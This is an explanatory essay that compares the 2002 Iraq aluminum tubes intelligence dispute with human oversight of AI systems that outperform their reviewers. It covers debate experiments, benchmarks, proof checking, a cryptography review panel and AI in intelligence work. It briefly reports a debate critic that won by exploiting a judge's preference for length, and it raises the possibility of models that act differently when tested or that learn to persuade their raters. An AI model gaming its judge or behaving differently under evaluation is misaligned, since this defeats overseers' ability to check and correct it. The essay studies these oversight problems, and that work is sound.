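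The model's best accuracy was 74.7 percent with a critic and 72.6 percent without. Training on the true answers gave 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. The two-point gain is small, but a developer without the true answers wouldn't know when to stop training, and training too long reduced accuracy much less under debate.

This worked only after the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic learned to write at length and won almost every time because the judge favored longer criticism. The researchers expect training by debate to end this way unless someone restrains the debaters. But a short limit keeps an honest critic from explaining a complicated error.

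### Choosing between research proposals

Much of the work that AI companies want to automate, including choosing which safety research to do, lacks the universally accepted answers that programming problems and stories have. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models make that choice. A model read two research proposals, with no advocates arguing for either, and had to say which one experienced safety researchers would prefer.

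Researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test contained only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and came from researchers who felt strongly. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of these pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. Most models were close to the 50 percent they would get by guessing.

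With 92 pairs, guessing scores between about 40 and 60 percent 19 times out of 20, so even Fable 5's result is at the edge of what guessing would produce. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models at other work. The test is too small to show which model judges proposals best.

The researchers also agreed with each other only about 53 percent of the time before their discussions, when answers weren't filtered for confidence. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. Because the test's answer key consists of the researchers' preferences, it can't show whether a model that disagrees with them has poor judgment or is sometimes right.

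### What the experiments leave out

In the experiments, an advocate defends whatever side it is given, or the answer it has just produced, and has nothing at stake outside the session. The CIA had to justify seizing a shipment of tubes and defend a year of its own papers. The judges' incentives also differed. Michael and colleagues scored their judges only on the probability they gave to the right answer, with a small deduction for each extra round. A judge who gave it 80 percent scored −0.32 before the deduction, and one who gave it 20 percent scored −2.32. White House officials faced no such penalty for misplaced confidence, and some may have preferred one of the answers.

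The experimenters hide evidence from the judge, but both advocates have all of it. In 2002 the advocates lacked evidence too, and NGIC's rocket analysts didn't even have the dimensions of Iraq's rocket. The software in the story experiments also guarantees that quotations are genuine. The inspectors' records of Iraq's old tubes had no such guarantee, and for years the only evidence of which alloy the tubes were made from was Iraq's own statement.

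Debaters also get equal space, and the judge reads both of them. No one in these experiments could send the judge 15 papers that the other side never saw, or decide which test results to release. Until September 2002, most senior officials were therefore in something closer to a consultancy than a debate, and they couldn't always question the consultant. An experimenter could reproduce this by letting one advocate choose which documents the judge and the other advocate receive. That would test how much of debate's advantage remains when one side controls the evidence, which matters because the judge may not know that it does.

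The most important difference between these experiments and the tubes dispute is that an experimenter can look up the answer. This let Elasky and colleagues tell which critics were worth hearing, and it let researchers establish that debate beat consultancy. It also means that researchers mostly study questions with two possible answers, one of them known to be right. The tubes dispute had a third possible answer, which neither agency was defending: the tubes might have been for rockets, with a few thousand diverted to centrifuges. The Iraq Survey Group gave its answer in 2004, relying on interviews and drawings that no one in Washington could have obtained before the war.

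## How far the tubes dispute resembles the oversight of more capable AI

The Iraq Survey Group found out what the tubes were for by questioning the engineers who had ordered them. Someone who oversees an AI system may never get such an answer, which is one reason to read the tubes dispute as a warning about AI. Written out as an argument, the warning has four steps:

1. People who reviewed the tubes in 2001 and 2002 had to judge technical claims that they could not check.
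2. Most of them chose wrongly.
3. People who oversee AI systems more capable than themselves will face a wider capability gap, meaning the distance between what a reviewer can verify and what the expert or system under review can do.
4. So they will choose wrongly too.

The argument also assumes, without stating it, that the reviewers of 2002 chose wrongly because of the gap. That is its weakest part.

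### Whether the gap caused the mistake

A reviewer in 2002 could not have estimated how much gas a narrow rotor would lose, but could have tested the most important claim, that the tubes were wrong for rockets. Many of the people who misjudged the tubes never tried to test it, and some may not have wanted to. An AI company that has spent heavily on a model also has reasons to hope that the model's answers are right. But this similarity is a warning about careless or reluctant reviewers, and it would apply even if AI systems never became more capable than people.

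Technical expertise did not reliably lead to the right answer. The WINPAC analyst had worked on centrifuges and NGIC's analysts were the government's designated rocket experts, yet both were wrong, while INR, which had no engineers of either kind, was right. Two of the four agencies that analyzed evidence from every kind of source were right about the tubes, so the claim that most reviewers chose wrongly depends partly on counting agencies that probably just followed the CIA.

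A defender of the argument can answer that INR succeeded by relying on DOE's knowledge, which closed most of the gap in expertise. That seems right. DOE's specialists understood the CIA's claims, disagreed with them and put their reasons in writing. Overseers of AI therefore need to worry about whether they will have similar help, which would require a person or system that can match the AI under review without sharing its mistakes.

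Experiments are better evidence than the tubes dispute that a wider gap between overseers and those they oversee leads to worse choices. Engels and colleagues varied the gap between overseer and opponent within the same game, and overseers succeeded less often as it grew. In 2002, the gap coincided with secrecy, memories of 1991 and an approaching war, and nobody can separate their effects.

### One case, chosen because it failed

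The tubes dispute is famous because the choice went wrong. Suppose governments have faced 1,000 technical disputes of this kind since the Second World War. Generalists would have chosen wrongly in about 50 of them if their error rate were 5 percent, and in about 500 if it were 50 percent. A writer looking for a vivid failure would find one either way. The existence of a case like the tubes is almost equally likely at both error rates, so by Bayes' rule it is almost no evidence for one over the other.

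To estimate the failure rate, someone would have to pick a sample of disputes without knowing how they ended. That would be hard, because committees don't hold long investigations into shipments that analysts correctly ignored, so disputes that end well leave few records.

The tubes dispute is a single case, but it shows that having experts and time to consult them does not guarantee the right decision. The US government employed centrifuge engineers, had more than a year to consult them and had a great deal at stake, yet the public still heard the wrong view as the main one. If one bad decision about an AI system could do irreversible harm, the possibility of a similar failure is worth preparing for. But the case supports only the claim that overseers *may* choose wrongly, which is weaker than the argument's conclusion.

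### How wide the gap is now

In some fields, AI systems already outperform the people who write their tests. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test by Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru. Raju and a colleague collected 50 unpublished research problems, each about a day's work for a leading specialist. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to solve nearly 90 percent of them. When the researchers showed it the human solutions and asked it to find its errors, it replied that the mistakes were in the human solutions. It had answered 49 of the 50 problems correctly.

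The physicists could still confirm the errors once the model had pointed them out. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin admitted writing one of the wrong answers. A reviewer may therefore be able to recognize a mistake they couldn't have found, so their disadvantage can be smaller than the difference in ability suggests.

On less clearly defined work, human experts can still see where AI falls short. In *Is Physics Dead?*, Sous (2026) writes that models used on a research project drift, make inconsistent choices and forget what they have already established. Even when they have the technical knowledge, they often can't work out what to do next. This is one physicist's impression, not a measurement, but someone who can see such failures can still supervise the work.

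Overseers therefore already face a wider gap on some calculations, but it is still a forecast that they will face one on whole research projects and on much of the other work that companies most want to hand over.

### What makes an AI system harder to review

Somebody could explain the reasoning behind almost every claim about the tubes. DOE's analysts, for example, asked Gernot Zippe how thick a rotor wall should be. *AI's black box problem* (Malone, 2026) describes how physicists are now asking what to do if AI gives answers that nobody understands. Length alone can make an argument too hard to follow. Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines of code, which would take about nine years to read at one line every five seconds for 2,000 hours a year.

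Rival AI systems may also make the same mistakes. DOE and the IAEA had worked on different machines in different countries, so their agreement about the tubes was informative. AI companies train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods, so two of their systems can share an error without either copying the other. Their agreement may then be little more informative than a single system's answer.

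The volume of output is a separate difficulty. The CIA wrote about 15 reports on the tubes in 17 months, whereas OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once in October 2026. A mathematician who spent a week on each paper would need about 14 years. Three of the papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog.

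An AI system's motives are also harder to work out. A reviewer in 2002 could work out that if the CIA changed its mind, it would have to justify the seizure of the tubes. An AI system has no career or reputation of the ordinary kind. Its training may have given it a tendency to convince whoever rates its answers, but an outsider couldn't tell this from its circumstances.

The interests of the people around the system are easier to examine. Kagan-Kans reports that OpenAI gives Karch a free high-tier subscription. That is no reason to doubt Karch's account, since it includes his own mistake, but anyone choosing outside reviewers for OpenAI's models would want to know about the subscription.

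### What makes it easier

The WINPAC analyst had committed himself in writing before he met his critics. An overseer can question a fresh copy of an AI system that remembers no earlier answers and so has none to defend. The overseer can also change one fact at a time. One copy might receive the tubes' measurements with Iraq named as the buyer, and another the same measurements with Italy named, a test nobody could have run on an analyst who already knew whose tubes they were. If the copies disagree about whether the tubes would work in a rocket, the buyer's name has influenced a technical judgment.

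Asking an AI system the same question repeatedly catches careless slips but not mistakes that come from training. If the system has learned the wrong thickness for Zippe's rotors, every copy will probably repeat the error.

Overseers can also build an AI's track record much faster. Eight correct answers out of ten are weak evidence that an expert is right 80 percent of the time rather than 60 percent, but 40 out of 50 favor the higher figure by nearly 100 to 1. An intelligence analyst might need a career to face 50 questions with clear answers. GPT-6 Astra answered Raju's 50 questions for less than $3 each on average.

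But an exam is reliable only if its answer key is correct. Sous describes how experts at Yale regraded well-known physics tests for AI. On public leaderboards, leading models appeared to fail half the questions or more, but the regrading showed that many of the evaluations were broken and that the models were close to the top of the leading tests. An overseer who relied on the published scores would have underestimated the systems.

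Raju does not plan a second version of the test. He told Kagan-Kans that researchers can keep asking AI about open problems, "But that's not an evaluation", since nobody has the answers. Tests with known answers therefore become unavailable at about the point where an overseer most needs them. A good record on physics calculations would also have been weak evidence that a system could work out what Iraq wanted the tubes for. And a system that recognizes a test may behave differently on a real question.

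### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, people can now accept an argument that none of them has followed. If the theorem and its proof are written in a language such as Lean, a program can check that every step follows from the rules. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had proved, in this form, that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it was mathematically well defined. The ordinary written version runs to 1,147 pages (Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*).

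OpenAI had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" for its new results, which its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* compares to raw research data. Five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, took on the Yang–Mills proof. Their main job was to check that the proof's definitions and problem statement had their usual meanings in physics and mathematics.

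In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain that they found the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which OpenAI's submission passed. They wrote that a computer determines whether a proof is valid, but people have to determine "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

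An example from Xena shows how easily a statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, so a version stated for them without excluding zero is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept that version as well formed but reject any proof of it.

The proof checker exposes a misstatement that makes a theorem false, but not one that makes it weaker, since a weaker theorem still has a valid proof. The Yang–Mills committee's first objection concerned a weakened theorem. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, the code for a paper on Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, proves one of the paper's corollaries.

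The CIA's spin tests could easily cause a similar confusion, because even a perfect result would have shown only that a tube could spin fast enough, not what Iraq wanted it for.

Computer checking still saves people a great deal of work. The company Axiom Math has produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of mathematical symmetry. The file that states the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of code, but a reader needs only the about 5,600 lines containing the definitions to understand what has been proved. Even that is a lot to read, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions.

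The Yang–Mills experts also had to decide who could see the evidence, and when. They withheld the proof while they checked it, which frustrated other scientists. On 9 November they announced the release of part of it, according to *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (Lausson, 2026). On 25 November they released everything else they had, marked as unassessed. They still thought a short delay was useful but concluded that the group applying such a policy shouldn't also set it. In 2002 the CIA both wrote the papers on the tubes and decided who would receive them.

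However, a proof checker could not have settled the tubes dispute. A computer could have confirmed the stress in a spinning rotor, but nobody disputed that. There is no formal statement of what Iraq intended for a computer to check, nor is there one of whether an AI system is safe to release.

### What cryptographers told everyone else

Most people who depend on encryption can't judge an attack on it. In November 2026 Anthropic used an unreleased AI model to find an attack on lattice cryptography, whose security rests on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. The US standards agency NIST uses such problems in its ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers.

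Anthropic shared the results on 16 November with several cryptographers who belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 specialists who serve in a personal capacity. Otto (2026) reported on 29 November, in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, that the group became public amid rumors that AI had broken widely used encryption.

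The panel published its conclusions the next day. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why an impressive theoretical attack posed no immediate danger. Let n be the size of each structured part of the lattice. If the computation an attack needs grows like 2ⁿ, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises it from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². The computation needed for the new attack grows roughly like n to the power log n. Taking that formula literally, with base-2 logarithms, the same doubling raises it only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. Increasing n therefore adds much less protection than cryptographers had thought.

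But the NIST standards keep n at 256 and gain security by using more of these parts. The simple formula also leaves out factors that are huge in practice. CIRG estimated that breaking even the smallest versions of the standards this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Earlier attacks would take vastly fewer, and they were already infeasible.

The panel's advice was plain enough for a company director to follow. It recommended continuing the move to the new standards, choosing the highest security level that each use allows, and building systems in which one method can quickly replace another. It also warned that the attack would probably improve soon. On 3 December, NIST (2026) stated that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

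| | The tubes | The lattice findings |
|---|---|---|
| Outside reviewers | Contractors already advising the CIA | Cryptographers from universities and companies |
| What they received | A file without the other side's analysis | Anthropic's mathematical results |
| Time before they reported | One day | Two weeks |
| When the public could read the main evidence | Mostly after the invasion | The day the panel reported |
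| Responsible official body | The joint nuclear committee, which gave no judgment | NIST, which gave one three days later |

The cryptographers did much better, but they had an easier job. They were explaining one mathematical result, and no other experts were publicly insisting that it meant the opposite. Journalists could also consult the reviewers immediately. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, told readers the same day that the attack was theoretical, whereas the first detailed newspaper article on the tubes did not mention any dispute.

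The reviewers had a stake in the outcome. NIST was judging its own standards, and one CIRG member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research, had helped design both of them. They may therefore have had reason to play down an attack. However, the panel urged NIST to standardize alternatives based on different mathematics. This counts in its favor, because alternatives would be unnecessary if everyone could be sure of the existing standards.

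CIRG also used AI models to help optimize the attack and estimate the resources it would need. If those models shared a blind spot with Anthropic's, both could have missed the same more efficient attack. The estimate has a very large margin, so a modest error wouldn't matter, but a better attack might. Experts can base their reassurance only on the attacks they know about. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an AI-found attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review.

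Another discovery that autumn more closely resembled the tubes dispute, because outsiders could not examine the evidence. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the older cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Secrecy is easier to defend here than it was for the tubes, because publishing the details could help attackers before users have time to replace the older cryptography.

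People outside could still look at what the companies did. Both said they would replace their own vulnerable systems by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. This is expensive, and they would have little reason to do it if they doubted their findings, but outsiders can't learn from it how serious the weaknesses are.

### AI in intelligence analysis

Some of the agencies that argued about the tubes now use AI. The CIA, the NSA and DIA are reorganizing to adopt it quickly, according to *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026). CIA director John Ratcliffe said the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach: "We have to move fast. We have to be aggressive" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns that the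 agencies risk becoming obsolete if they don't change.

In *ai and expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin describes intelligence as delegation. Leaders can't watch a foreign missile site or sit in on another government's meetings, so they delegate both the watching and the interpreting. If an analyst then passes some of the interpreting to an AI system, leaders must not only decide whether to trust the analyst but also depend on how well the analyst can judge the system.

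One reported failure closely resembles the tubes dispute. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military about a Chinese ship in the Middle East that was supposedly carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The military began planning to act. The report was false, and someone had used AI in producing it, according to sources cited in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Acting on it could have done far more harm than the seizure in Jordan, because it would have meant confronting China during a war.

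Reporters learned of the incident because it went wrong, so, like the tubes dispute, it is poor evidence of how often such failures happen. Its investigators may have one advantage over the Senate committee, which had to rely on what analysts remembered two years later. If the military kept the exact version of the AI system and the material it received, investigators could run the system again on that material and see whether it makes the same mistake.
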